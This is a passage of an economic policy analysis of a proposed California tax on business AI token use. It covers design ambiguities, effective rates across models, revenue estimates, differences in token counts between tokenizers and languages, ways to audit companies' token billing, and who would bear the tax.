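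The term "large-scale" doesn't set the threshold that an exemption needs. It could refer to the size of a company or to how much AI it uses. A startup with 20 employees that runs AI agents day and night may use more tokens than a supermarket chain with 5,000. A threshold based on staff or sales would tax the supermarket chain and exempt the startup, while one based on tokens could do the reverse.

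In its descriptions of the tax, the campaign never specifies which tokens count as Californian, which could matter more than any other part of the design. Suppose an insurer in Sacramento uses Claude to handle a claim from a driver in Nevada, and the model runs in a data center in Oregon. California could tax the tokens under a rule based on where Anthropic has its headquarters, which is San Francisco, or where the insurer is, but not under a rule based on where the data center is or where the driver lives.

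The choice would greatly change the size of the tax. Under a headquarters rule, California would try to tax nearly everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google process for businesses, including work for a carmaker in Germany. The companies could respond by moving, and other states and countries would object. Under a rule based on the customer's location, California would tax only its own businesses' use, a much smaller amount, but an AI company would gain nothing by moving to Texas. Mahan's worry about companies leaving therefore applies mainly to the headquarters rule.

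Steyer argued on his website that "California built the AI industry," which is a reason to tax the companies based there. But he described the proposal as a tax on "business AI use," which sounds like a tax on customers, wherever the model was built.

Steyer said in San Diego that the details would have to be negotiated, but he didn't say whether he meant with legislators or with the AI companies. Candidates often leave such details until after an election, and he could reasonably have waited for expert advice. But he was also promising to put the tax to a popular vote, and voters would have needed to know the details before approving it.

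The March plan does not specify the fund's size, but Barrientos, in *California Billionaire Wants to Tax AI by the Token*, mistakenly described a "$2.4 billion fund." That number is Forbes's estimate of Steyer's personal wealth, which Gizmodo had quoted in its report on the town hall.

The plan also gives no tax rate. The phrase "a fraction of a cent" comes from the website and Steyer's post, not the plan. In mid-May, Bloomberg Government noted that the campaign still had not given a figure. The phrase could mean half a cent or a ten-thousandth of a cent, and the first rate would be 5,000 times the second.

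## What a fraction of a cent per token would cost and raise

A tax of a tenth of a cent per token would be far more than the price of the tokens. AI companies sell tokens by the million, and a tenth of a cent on each of a million tokens is $1,000. If those tokens cost $10, the tax is 100 times the price. The contract summary described earlier uses about 5,000 tokens and costs 7.2 cents with Claude Fable 5.2, and the tax on it would be about $5.

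Steyer's "fraction of a cent" would therefore have to be a very small fraction. The table shows some possible rates for tokens that sell for $10 per million.

| Tax per token | Tax per million tokens | Tax as a share of a $10 price |
|---|---|---|
| Half a cent | $5,000 | 50,000% |
| A tenth of a cent | $1,000 | 10,000% |
| A thousandth of a cent | $10 | 100% |
| A ten-thousandth of a cent | $1 | 10% |
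| 0.00003 cents | 30 cents | 3% |

The last rate, three hundred-thousandths of a cent per token, is equivalent to Amodei's 3% levy. That figure would be awkward in campaign material, so Steyer understandably used a vaguer phrase. But the phrase also covers the first three rates, any of which would at least double what businesses pay.

A tax of a fraction of a cent would make more sense if a "unit of data" were a thousand tokens. A tenth of a cent per thousand tokens is $1 per million, or 10% of a price of $10 per million. But *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era* (2026), the May plan from Tom Steyer's campaign, calls the levy a "token tax" and doesn't otherwise define the unit. The campaign had probably not settled on a rate.

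Mark Cuban, another billionaire investor, did give a number when he proposed a federal token tax that month. Digital Today reported that his tax would be less than 50 cents per million tokens, or less than 0.00005 cents per token. For tokens that cost $10 per million, that is less than 5% of the price.

### One rate, very different prices

For a per-unit tax on tokens, the effective rate is the tax divided by the price:

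**effective rate = t ÷ p**

Here t is the tax per million tokens and p is the price per million. A 30-cent tax on tokens that cost $10 has an effective rate of 3%, but many tokens cost much more or less than $10.

The next table applies the 30-cent tax to four models, using list prices from Anthropic's *Claude Platform*, OpenAI and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models and runs them for paying customers. The average prices are based on four input tokens for each output token, as in the contract summary.

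| Model | Average price per million tokens | A 3% tax, per million tokens | Effective rate of a 30-cent tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (leading model) | $18.00 | 54 cents | 1.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (leading model) | $14.40 | 43 cents | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | $0.31 | 0.9 cents | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (cheap model) | $0.18 | 0.5 cents | 167% |

The same 30 cents adds little to the price of the two leading models but nearly doubles the price of the open-weight one. To tax all four at 3%, a state would have to charge 54 cents for GPT-6 Astra and about half a cent for Haiku. Lawmakers could set a separate rate for each model, but they would have to revise the rates every time a company changed its prices.

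DeepSeek also charges double during peak hours on weekdays, which fall in the evening and at night in California. The table uses the off-peak price, which a Californian office would normally pay. At the peak price, the effective rate of the 30-cent tax would be 49%.

Even with one model, the effective rate depends on the work. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model many times, reread their own work dozens or even hundreds of times, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). AI companies charge the discounted price described earlier for this repeated text. Suppose an agent using Fable 5.2 gets through a million tokens, of which 900,000 are repeated text, 80,000 are new input and 20,000 are output. The bill is:

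- repeated text: 900,000 × $0.20 ÷ 1,000,000 = 18 cents
- new input, at the higher price for text the system stores for reuse: 80,000 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 80 cents
- output: 20,000 × $40 ÷ 1,000,000 = 80 cents
- total: $1.78

A 30-cent tax would add 17% to this bill, compared with 2.1% for the same model's contract summary. With Haiku, the agent's million tokens would cost about 3 cents, and the tax would be ten times that. A per-unit tax would therefore add proportionally much more to an agent's bill than list prices suggest. OpenRouter, which gives customers access to models from many companies, found that agents sent 79% of its tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025.

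### Falling prices

The next table shows how the effective rate of a 50-cent tax, the upper limit of Cuban's proposal, would have changed as prices moved recently. It uses the same mix of input and output as before. The older prices come from Anthropic, from eesel AI's *Anthropic API pricing in 2026* (2026) and from an earlier version of DeepSeek's price list.

| Type of model | Earlier price per million tokens | Later price per million tokens | Effective rate, earlier | Effective rate, later |
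|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leading model | $27.00 (Opus 4.1, October 2025) | $14.40 (Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Anthropic's small model | $1.80 (Haiku 4.5, September 2026) | $0.18 (Haiku 5.5, November 2026) | 28% | 278% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.17 (May 2026) | $0.31 (September 2026, off-peak) | 298% | 162% |

The price of Anthropic's leading model fell by almost half in about a year, while the model became much more capable. In less than three months, Haiku's price fell by 90% for requests of up to 100,000 tokens and by 50% for longer ones. A 3% tax would have fallen in proportion to these prices.

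DeepSeek, by contrast, released a new version of V4 Flash over the summer at almost twice the previous price, or nearly four times as much at peak hours. Because the weights are public, other companies can sell the same family of models, and some have charged less. In April, Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* listed the model at an average of 11 cents per million tokens on the same mix. A 50-cent tax would have been more than four times that price.

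Some critics assume that prices fall much faster. According to one objection summarized in The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years, so a fixed tax would become "confiscatory." At that rate, a price of $10 per million tokens would fall to 0.025 cents in two years, far below any of the list prices above. The 200-fold figure may describe the cost of matching a fixed level of ability, which falls faster than the price of the best current model. Businesses would pay the tax on the models they use, so list prices are the better guide.

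The slower decline is still enough to cause trouble. If prices fall by a share d each year, the effective rate after n years is:

**(t ÷ p) ÷ (1 − d)ⁿ**

where p is the price at the start. If the price of Fable-class tokens halves every year, a 50-cent tax rises from 3.5% to 14% in two years and 56% in four. In the fifth year it passes 100%.

Newer models can partly offset this by doing the same work with fewer tokens. In tests by the software company Box, which Anthropic quotes on its sales page, Claude Opus 5.5 used a third as many tokens as its predecessor, so a fixed tax per token on that work would have fallen by two-thirds. Anthropic presumably chose one of its better results, and the spread of agents increases token use.

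Lawmakers could also lower the rate each year in line with token prices, much as California raises its fuel tax in line with consumer prices. The newsletter warned that revenue from such a tax would collapse, but that would happen only if token use grew more slowly than prices fell. So far, use has grown very fast.

### How many tokens there are to tax

Google has published more about its token volumes than most AI companies. In May 2026 it was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) tokens a month, up from 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion a year before that, according to *I/O 2026*, an edited speech by its chief executive (Pichai, 2026).

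Business customers probably account for a minority of these tokens. Google separately counts the tokens that pass through its APIs, which let other companies' software use its models. In May these came to about 19 billion a minute, or 820 trillion a month, roughly a quarter of the total. Much of the rest presumably came from Google's own products, such as Search and the Gemini app. A tax on everything "processed by Big Tech" could therefore have about four times the base of a tax on business customers, at least at Google.

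Google's API volume has kept growing, reaching about 22 billion tokens a minute by July (Google, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026) and nearly 32 billion by October (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). At October's pace, Google would process about 17 quadrillion API tokens in a year.

A small group of customers accounts for a lot of this. Pichai said that more than 375 of Google's cloud customers had each used over a trillion tokens in the previous 12 months. Each would have owed more than $1 billion at a tenth of a cent per token, or more than $500,000 at Cuban's 50 cents per million.

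OpenRouter's volume grew even faster, rising 46-fold from 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. At that later rate, it would handle 13 quadrillion tokens a year. Part of the growth may reflect customers moving to OpenRouter. Adding its total to Google's could count some tokens twice, because some OpenRouter customers use Google's models.

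The revenue from a percentage tax is harder to estimate because companies often combine AI sales with other revenue in their accounts. Google reported that its cloud revenue grew 82% in the second quarter of 2026, but that revenue includes data storage and ordinary computing. A 3% tax would raise $300 million for every $10 billion that AI companies earn from Californian businesses.

Pichai's speech also suggests that large customers pay much less on average than the $14.40 per million tokens in the first table of model prices. He said that top companies were processing about a trillion tokens a day, and that moving 80% of this work to Gemini 3.5 Flash would save them over $1 billion a year. Eighty percent of a trillion tokens a day is 292 trillion a year, so the saving is about $3.40 per million tokens. He also said that Flash cost less than half as much as comparable models. If so, the companies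 were paying between $3.40 and $6.80 per million. This estimate relies on round numbers from a sales pitch.

### What California could collect

Steyer's two plans don't include an estimate of how much the tax would raise, even though the May plan relies on it to help pay for the electrical grid, housing, wildfire prevention and parks, among other things. The low and high cases below are this report's own estimates. Each is the tax rate times the number of tokens times California's share of them. Both assume that businesses would buy as many tokens after the tax as before.

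| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Business tokens worldwide, per year | 17 quadrillion | 84 quadrillion |
| California's share | 4% | 15% |
| Tokens taxed in California, per year | 0.67 quadrillion | 12.6 quadrillion |
| Average price per million tokens | $1 | $3 |
| Sales to Californian businesses, per year | $0.7 billion | $38 billion |

The low case counts only Google's API, so the true number of tokens must be higher. The high case assumes the whole market is five times as large, which is a guess about OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and everyone else. California produces close to 4% of the world's economic output, and the high share allows for its large technology industry. The $3 price is a little below the range from Pichai's figures because prices have fallen since May and many businesses use cheap models. The high case implies worldwide sales of about $250 billion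 a year.

The next table includes a 10% tax alongside the rates already discussed. Fortune (2026) reported that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would be willing to pay that much on its token use. The payment per resident is the revenue divided by 40 million, which is close to Gizmodo's figure for the state's population.

| Tax | Revenue per year, low case | Revenue per year, high case | Per resident, low case | Per resident, high case |
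|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of the price | $20 million | $1.1 billion | $0.50 | $28 |
| 10% of the price | $67 million | $3.8 billion | $1.70 | $95 |
| 50 cents per million tokens | $340 million | $6.3 billion | $8.40 | $158 |

California's state budget is more than $300 billion a year. In the high case, a 3% tax would cover less than 0.4% of it, and the 50-cent tax about 2%. In the low case, neither tax would cover much more than 0.1%. A literal tax of a tenth of a cent per token would raise $670 billion in the low case, more than twice the budget. In the high case it would raise $12.6 trillion, roughly three times California's annual economic output. Nobody could pay that, which rules out the literal version.

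The two cases are far apart, and the only outside estimate falls between them. Cuban expected his federal tax to raise around $10 billion a year at first, according to Shark Tank Blog's *Mark Cuban Wants to Tax Every AI Token*. A fan site is a weak source, but the number is plausible. At 50 cents per million tokens, raising $10 billion would take 20 quadrillion tokens a year, about twice the volume of Google's API at the time. California accounts for about 14% of the US economy, so its share of Cuban's revenue would be $1.4 billion. A 3% tax on California's share of those tokens, at average prices of $1 to $3 per million, would raise between $84 million and $250 million.

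Allowing for growth in token use since Cuban spoke, the author's best guess is that a 3% tax on Californian businesses would raise a few hundred million dollars a year. That is less than the roughly $1 billion a year from each of the two tax measures Steyer campaigned for earlier. It is also far less than the tens of billions of dollars that California's proposed one-time tax on billionaires would raise, according to Fortune (2026).

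The per-unit estimates look better but are less reliable, because they assume that the tax wouldn't change usage. Fifty cents per million tokens is 17% of the average price in the high case and 50% in the low case. If their bills rose by half, businesses would surely use fewer tokens or different models, and the tax would raise less. Fixed usage is a much safer assumption for a 3% tax.

Revenue from a per-unit tax also depends on whether the state taxes repeated text. If 90% of the tokens were text that agents had already sent, as in the earlier example, exempting it would cut the high-case revenue from $6.3 billion to $630 million. The same exemption would reduce revenue from a percentage tax much less, because customers pay little for those tokens.

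The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, made a related argument against taxing AI capital, the equipment and other investment behind AI. It argued that this tax base is too small, and too likely to shrink if taxed, to raise significant revenue. The point about size looks right for now for a low percentage tax on tokens in one state.

Two other choices could greatly increase the revenue. One is to tax the tokens AI companies process for their own use. Google's own developers were using more than 3 trillion tokens a day by May, up from half a trillion in March. At 50 cents per million tokens, Google would owe about $550 million a year on this use if all of it counted as Californian, which is more than the total revenue in the low case. A percentage tax would raise nothing from these tokens, because Google doesn't sell them.

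California could instead use the headquarters rule described earlier. The 50-cent tax would then raise $8.4 billion a year from Google's API alone, or $210 per resident, and a 3% tax would raise between $500 million and $1.5 billion. These figures assume that Google stays in California and that the law allows the state to tax work done for customers everywhere, which is doubtful.

A public fund would grow slowly on most of these amounts. If the state deposited $1.1 billion a year, the high-case revenue from a 3% tax, and earned 4% above inflation, the fund would take about eight years to reach $10 billion. At $300 million a year, it would take more than 20 years.

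Growth in AI use could shorten the wait. Google's API volume rose 40% in the three months to October, and a year at that pace would nearly quadruple it. If the whole market grew that fast while prices halved, high-case revenue from a 3% tax would rise from $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion. The 50-cent tax would raise $24 billion instead of $6.3 billion if usage stayed on that path, but its effective rate would double from 17% to 33%.

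## How tokens could be counted and the tax collected

A per-unit tax on tokens needs a common way to count them, and AI companies don't have one. A percentage tax on sales avoids most of the counting, but the government still has to find the sales and decide where they took place.

### Different counts for the same text

*How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. Counts from the most and least efficient tokenizers differed by about 20% to 50% for most kinds of text, and by 100% for long numbers and emojis. Technical papers took about 25% more tokens than essays of the same length, so a chemical company would owe more per page than a magazine.

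The gap is wider for some recent models. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, counted the tokens in 1,997 sentences of English news. The tokenizer behind Anthropic's recent models produced 84,000 tokens, while six others each produced between 52,000 and 54,000. At 50 cents per million tokens, the tax on these sentences would be 4.2 cents with Anthropic's tokenizer and about 2.6 cents with the others. Serval concluded that buyers should compare prices per document rather than per token. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, costs less per token than GPT-6 Astra but may not cost less per document.

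Token counts differ even more between languages. This table shows some of Serval's results for translations of the same news sentences, where 1.00 means the same number of tokens as the English version.

| Language | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Google (Gemma 3) | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.26 | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| French | 1.36 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
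| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

With these tokenizers, a Californian business that wrote to its customers in Spanish would owe 23% to 43% more per-unit tax than one that wrote in English. For Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, the tax could be about 2.4 to 14 times as high as for English. California has large Spanish-speaking and Khmer-speaking communities, so the difference would be a political problem as well as a technical one.

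The count can also change when a company updates its model. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7 in spring 2026 and kept its prices per token the same. It told customers that the same input could produce up to 35% more tokens. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison found a 46% increase on one long text, from 5,039 tokens to 7,335, and found that a large image took three times as many tokens as before.

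A per-unit tax on that text would have risen by 46% without any vote by legislators. A percentage tax would have risen too, because customers' bills did, but it would have stayed the same share of the bill. Conversely, a company could design a tokenizer that makes half as many tokens and charge twice as much for each. Its customers would pay the same as before, but its per-unit tax would fall by half.

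Some tokens never appear in the text that a customer writes or reads. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) describes a test in which eight AI systems responded to text with emojis. For text in Bangla, Grok-4-Fast used an average of 295 output tokens to produce fewer than three emojis, because the count included its hidden reasoning. The other seven systems used between 1.4 and 4.4 tokens per emoji. AI companies also add instructions to a customer's request. According to Anthropic, when a customer lets Claude operate a computer, the description of the necessary tools adds about 4,500 input tokens, almost as many as the whole contract summary in the earlier example.

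For images and sound, companies simply choose a conversion rule. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives these rates:

- a small image, up to 384 pixels on each side: 258 tokens
- a second of audio: 32 tokens
- a second of video: 263 tokens

OpenAI instead divides an image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and, in an example from its *Image input token and cost calculator*, multiplies the number of squares by 1.2. By that rule, the largest image in Google's first category would be about 173 tokens. The Chinese company Alibaba charges by the second, not by the token, for transcribing speech on the platform for its Qwen models. An hour-long recording of a meeting would therefore be 115,200 taxable tokens at Google and none at Alibaba, unless the law had its own conversion rule.

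A law would also have to specify which tokens to tax. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking AI billing that counts five kinds of tokens separately for each request: newly processed input, reused input, input stored for reuse, reasoning, and visible output. Steyer's "unit of data" could include all five or only visible output.

### The plan from Irwin, Wu and Barez

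The most detailed plan for collecting a token tax comes from Irwin and colleagues, who published it in March 2026. They propose a percentage of the bill, so customers would pay tax on an image or a reused token in proportion to its price. The tax would work as follows:

1. An AI company bills a customer for using a model and owes a percentage of the charge to the government of the place where the user is.
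2. The cloud company that owns the machines keeps its own record of the tokens processed.
3. The cloud company checks the AI company's figures, works out the tax and reports it to the government.

AI companies below some level of revenue would be exempt. The government where the user is located would receive the tax, so an AI company could not reduce its bill by moving its computing to a place with lower taxes. Countries without AI companies of their own would also get some revenue.

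Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies do the checking because they already record how much computing their customers use and whether it goes to training or inference. But some AI companies, such as Google, run their models in their own data centers. Irwin and colleagues would give such a company the duties of both an AI company and a cloud company, so it would be checking itself.

The checks have three stages, and the cloud company moves to the next one only if the previous one fails. The cloud company first compares the AI company's reported token counts with its own logs, which doesn't require access to the model's parameters or internal calculations.

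If that doesn't settle the matter, the company pays a "norm" charge based on the average number of tokens that similar models use per request, with separate norms for different languages. Irwin and colleagues take the idea from Norway's taxation of oil. An independent commission would set and update the norms.

Averages work badly when requests vary a lot. Suppose that of every ten requests to a type of model, nine use 5,000 tokens and one uses 200,000. The average is 24,500. A company that specializes in short requests would pay a norm charge on almost five times its real use. A company that specializes in long ones could report 25,000 tokens per request, just enough to avoid suspicion, and pay tax on an eighth of its real use.

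The last stage is an inspection inside the model, in which the law would require the AI company to show independent auditors how the model generated its answers so that they could confirm the count. Because companies would object to revealing valuable secrets, Irwin and colleagues want to keep inspections as a backstop. But they concede that audits from outside the model and norm charges "are unsolved problems," and that inspections would be necessary for now.

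### How companies could avoid the tax

Irwin and colleagues describe an AI company that charges its customers for every token but reports fewer to the government. It could do this by changing how it splits the text. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the answer "Damascus," which a model might generate as two tokens ("Dam" and "ascus"). The company could claim that there were four ("Da," "ma," "s" and "cus"), and the customer would have no way to know.

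This trick works much better for overcharging customers than for avoiding tax. To pay less tax, the company would have to report fewer tokens than the model used, but tokenizers are already designed to split text into few pieces. If the model used two tokens for "Damascus", the company could underreport by only one.

Researchers have nevertheless made progress on detecting false counts. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a test in which an auditor sends questions to a model and compares each answer's reported token count with the average number the model would use for the same words. The auditor accumulates evidence with each answer. In experiments, the test caught a dishonest company within about 70 answers, with the chance of accusing an honest one kept below 5%.

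The auditor needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token, which the owners of closed models are reluctant to share. The test also detects only overcounting, so a tax authority would need a version that detects undercounting.

The same researchers suggested charging by the character instead, which removes the reason to misreport how text was split into tokens. A tax per character would have the same advantage, and anybody could check the count for visible text. But it would create new differences between languages. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of AI models in many languages, notes that a Chinese character conveys more information than a Latin letter, so a Chinese document would be taxed less than its English translation. Outsiders would also still be unable to check the count for hidden reasoning.

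A simpler way to cheat is to leave out whole sales. The billing system from Du and colleagues detects this when customers reach a model through a middleman, such as OpenRouter. The middleman and the AI company both sign a record when a request passes between them. An auditor then matches each record to exactly one receipt, and can tell that somebody left out a request if it has no receipt. The system added 54 to 66 milliseconds to each request and rejected all 1,600 false claims that the researchers submitted with valid signatures.

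The system can only check the records it receives, and a buyer and seller who both want to hide a sale have no reason to provide them. Ordinary business taxes make hiding a sale less likely, because a firm needs its invoices to deduct its costs. With a 3% token tax, hiding a $1,000 AI bill would save $30, but a profitable corporation would lose a deduction worth $210 in federal tax. A tax on business use, as Steyer proposed, is therefore easier to enforce than a tax on households, which usually can't deduct their chatbot subscriptions.

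An AI company could also misreport which model it ran. Under the proposal from Irwin and colleagues, tax rates could differ between families of models, so a company would have a reason to claim that it ran a model with a lower rate. Irwin and colleagues suggest putting hidden marks in a model's output to identify it.

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, developed a different check. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and, after receiving an answer, demands a mathematical proof that the promised model produced it. Proofs are expensive, so the auditor asks for only a small random sample. The number needed is:

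**N = log(η) ÷ log(1 − αd)**

Here α is the share of requests on which the company cheats, d is the chance that one check detects cheating when it occurs, and η is the chance that no check catches the company. If the company cheats on 10% of requests and each check has only a 1% chance of detecting it, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching the company. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many requests the company handles, so checking adds very little work for a large company. In tests, the system slowed the models by less than 1%.

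The method shows whether the company handled the auditor's requests honestly, but not how many requests it received from everyone else, which is the most important number for a tax authority. Similarly, inspectors who buy coffee in a café can check that they got the right drink and a correct receipt, but they still won't know how many cups the café sold.

Special hardware could keep a more complete record. Some chips have a protected area that certifies which software ran on them, and Irwin and colleagues hope researchers can extend this to counting tokens. According to Guo and colleagues, the protection slows Nvidia's H100 chip by about 20%, and only certain Nvidia chips support it. Google and other companies that use different chips would need to redesign their systems at great expense.

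Hidden reasoning is harder to check because an auditor has no text to recount. *CoIn* (2025) describes how a company could pad the reasoning with random or repeated tokens and charge for them. To avoid tax, a company would instead report fewer reasoning tokens than the model produced. Irwin and colleagues suggest estimating the length of the reasoning from the question and the answer.

Such estimates can catch large underreports but probably not small ones. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) proposes checking whether the number of hidden tokens is within a reasonable range and whether those tokens contributed to the answer. A company that always reported 10% too few might never fall outside the range, and the second check looks for padding, not missing tokens. This problem matters less under a percentage tax than Irwin and colleagues suggest. They say that customers don't pay for hidden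 reasoning directly, but OpenAI and Google both charge for it as output, as *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) points out. It is therefore already part of the bill that the government would tax.

### Companies that run their own models

Self-hosting an open-weight model is the most serious of these problems because it is legal and leaves no bill to tax. If a company rents the machines, the cloud company can at least see that they are running inference, but no outside company has a record if the company owns them.

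Irwin and colleagues propose an international register of advanced AI chips, along with research on chips that could report how they are used. The register would show who owns a chip, but not how many tokens it processed or whether it was running a language model. Companies also use these kinds of chips to train models and simulate the weather. The register would also miss small models that run on ordinary computers. California could not set up an international register by itself.

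The state could ask companies to report their own use, then apply a percentage tax to the price other companies charge for the same model's tokens. But the state would again need a token count, and the only one would come from the company being taxed.

The number of companies that would switch to running models in-house depends on the type of tax. A firm that spends $100,000 a year on AI would save $3,000 by avoiding a 3% tax, which wouldn't pay for the engineers or machines it would need. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would add about 160% to the recent off-peak price of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model whose weights anyone can download. A firm that used this model heavily would have a strong reason to run it in-house.

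### Taxing computing operations instead

A government could tax the calculations a model performs. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act already uses the number of operations in training as a rough guide to how capable a model is. A FLOP tax would depend on the tokenizer and the language only to the extent that extra tokens take extra computing.

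Irwin and colleagues accept that FLOPs may be easier to audit than tokens, but they argue that FLOPs are a worse measure of the work that AI takes over from people. In their example, a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 output tokens, and the company then improves the model to write the same tokens with half as many operations. The website is worth as much and replaces as much human work, but the FLOP tax falls by half, while the token tax stays the same.

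This is true of a per-unit tax, but not necessarily of the percentage tax they propose. The table assumes that the 1,000 tokens first cost 4 cents, the price of Fable 5.2's output, and that all three taxes start at 3% of that.

| Tax | Before the improvement | After, if the price stays the same | After, if the price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax per FLOP | 0.12 cents | 0.06 cents | 0.06 cents |
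| Tax per token | 0.12 cents | 0.12 cents | 0.12 cents |
| 3% of the price | 0.12 cents | 0.12 cents | 0.06 cents |

If competition forces the company to pass on its savings, the percentage tax falls as much as the FLOP tax. The per-unit tax stays the same only if the number of tokens does, and a new tokenizer or a model that reasons less would change that number. None of the three taxes reliably tracks how much human work AI replaces.

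One advantage of a FLOP tax over a tax on sales is that it could apply to companies that run their own models. But the government would still need meters on their machines, and it would have to separate AI from other computing and inference from training. Irwin and colleagues add that a count of operations doesn't show which model a company used, so a government could not vary the rate by model. They consider a FLOP tax riskier for innovation than a token tax, but would be open to combining the two.

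### What a tax on revenue would solve

A single percentage tax on every AI sale, like Amodei's levy, hardly requires the government to know about tokens. Tokenizers, conversion rules for images and discounts for reused text affect the tax only by changing the customer's bill. A single rate also removes most of the reason for the audits that Irwin and colleagues describe. They need token counts and model types partly because they want different rates for different models and languages. With a single rate, tax officials could start with invoices and bank records, as they do for other businesses.

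Irwin and colleagues expect a token tax to encourage companies to use more efficient tokenizers. This argument, too, makes more sense for a per-unit tax, because under a percentage tax a company has no reason to switch unless doing so also lowers the customer's bill.

For some AI bills, a percentage tax would be easier to collect than a per-token tax. When a company buys Claude through Amazon's marketplace, its Amazon bill combines all of its use into a single line. Anthropic calculates the price in dollars, subtracts any discount, and converts the result into units worth one cent each. Amazon then handles the tax. It could easily add 3% to that line, but it could not calculate a per-token tax from the bill, because the same charge can cover very different numbers of tokens. A thousand units, or $10, would pay for 250,000 output tokens from Fable 5.2 or for 50 million tokens of reused input.

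A revenue tax would not remove the language gap, because a customer who needs twice as many tokens to work in Hindi pays twice as much for them and would owe twice as much tax. But the tax would be the same share of every bill, and the gap would shrink if AI companies improved their tokenizers or charged less per token for languages that need more tokens.

With the percentage tax, the state would still have to separate AI revenue from a company's other revenue. Anthropic charges $10 for every thousand web searches that Claude performs, and lawmakers would have to decide whether that counts as AI revenue. Bundles are a bigger problem. If a $20 monthly subscription includes email, storage and an AI assistant, the seller has an incentive to claim that the assistant accounts for only $1 of the price. A state could require sellers to use the assistant's standalone price, but not every assistant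 is sold separately.

An AI company could also reduce the tax by selling to another part of its group at an artificially low price, or by providing AI in exchange for something other than money. Tax authorities have long dealt with such arrangements, so they would probably find them easier to police than hidden tokens. A percentage tax would still miss the AI that AI companies use themselves.

A user's location can also be hard to determine. Irwin and colleagues assume that an AI company bills each user in a particular place, which is usually true of a household. But a firm with its headquarters in Texas and half its staff in California may receive one bill, addressed to Texas. Customers can pay Anthropic 10% extra to keep their inference within the United States, but this only controls where the model runs and doesn't show where its users are. California would need the firm to report how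 much of its AI use took place in the state.

Steyer's version would also have to separate businesses from consumers. A firm could avoid the tax by telling employees to buy personal AI subscriptions and then reimbursing them, because the AI company would see only household customers. The tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would have the opposite problem. It exempts business customers, so people would gain by presenting personal use as business use. A tax on every AI sale would avoid both problems, but it would also charge the families that Steyer's campaign promised to exempt.

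## Who would bear the tax, and what it would discourage

Families would bear part of a tax on business AI use even if the law exempted them. A bank that pays more for AI can raise its fees, and if competition prevents that, it has less left for its staff and shareholders. The share of a tax that reaches buyers as higher prices, called its pass-through, depends on how buyers and sellers respond to the tax, not on which of them sends the money to the government. Steyer's campaign described both a tax on businesses that use AI and a tax on "Big Tech," but if the two covered the same tokens, either would have about the same effect on prices.

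### From AI companies to their customers

In a competitive market, the pass-through of a small tax is:

**S ÷ (S + D)**

S is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which sellers increase what they offer when the price they receive rises by 1%. D is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price they pay rises by 1%. The side that responds less to price changes bears more of the tax.

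Suppose tokens cost $10 per million and the government adds a tax of 30 cents. If the elasticity of supply (S) is 3 and the elasticity of demand (D) is 1, the pass-through to buyers is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%. Buyers pay $10.225, and sellers keep $9.925 after tax. Buyers pay 2.25% more, so they buy 2.25% fewer tokens. Sellers receive 0.75% less and, with an elasticity of 3, also offer 2.25% fewer, so supply still equals demand.

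A tax in California alone would fall more heavily on buyers than a worldwide tax, because AI companies can sell the same computing capacity elsewhere. Suppose the elasticities of supply and demand are both 1 worldwide, and California buys 10% of all tokens. A worldwide tax would then have a pass-through of 50%. But if a Californian tax lowered pre-tax prices by 1%, AI companies would supply 1% less in total, and customers outside California would buy 1% more. Together these changes would cut the supply to California by 19%. The elasticity of supply to California is therefore 19, and the pass-through is 19 ÷ (19 + 1), or 95%.

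AI companies' pricing habits support the same conclusion. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that the list price of a closed model changed in only 4.8% of months. A company would therefore probably keep its list price and add the tax as a separate line on Californian bills.

The formula assumes that no seller can set its own price, which isn't quite true of AI. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the chief economist of Ramp, a business spending platform, as saying that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power." Anthropic's customers on Ramp were paying an average of 90 cents per million tokens, compared with 48 cents for OpenAI's. A company in that position could afford to absorb some of the tax, but it would have little reason to do so for one state.

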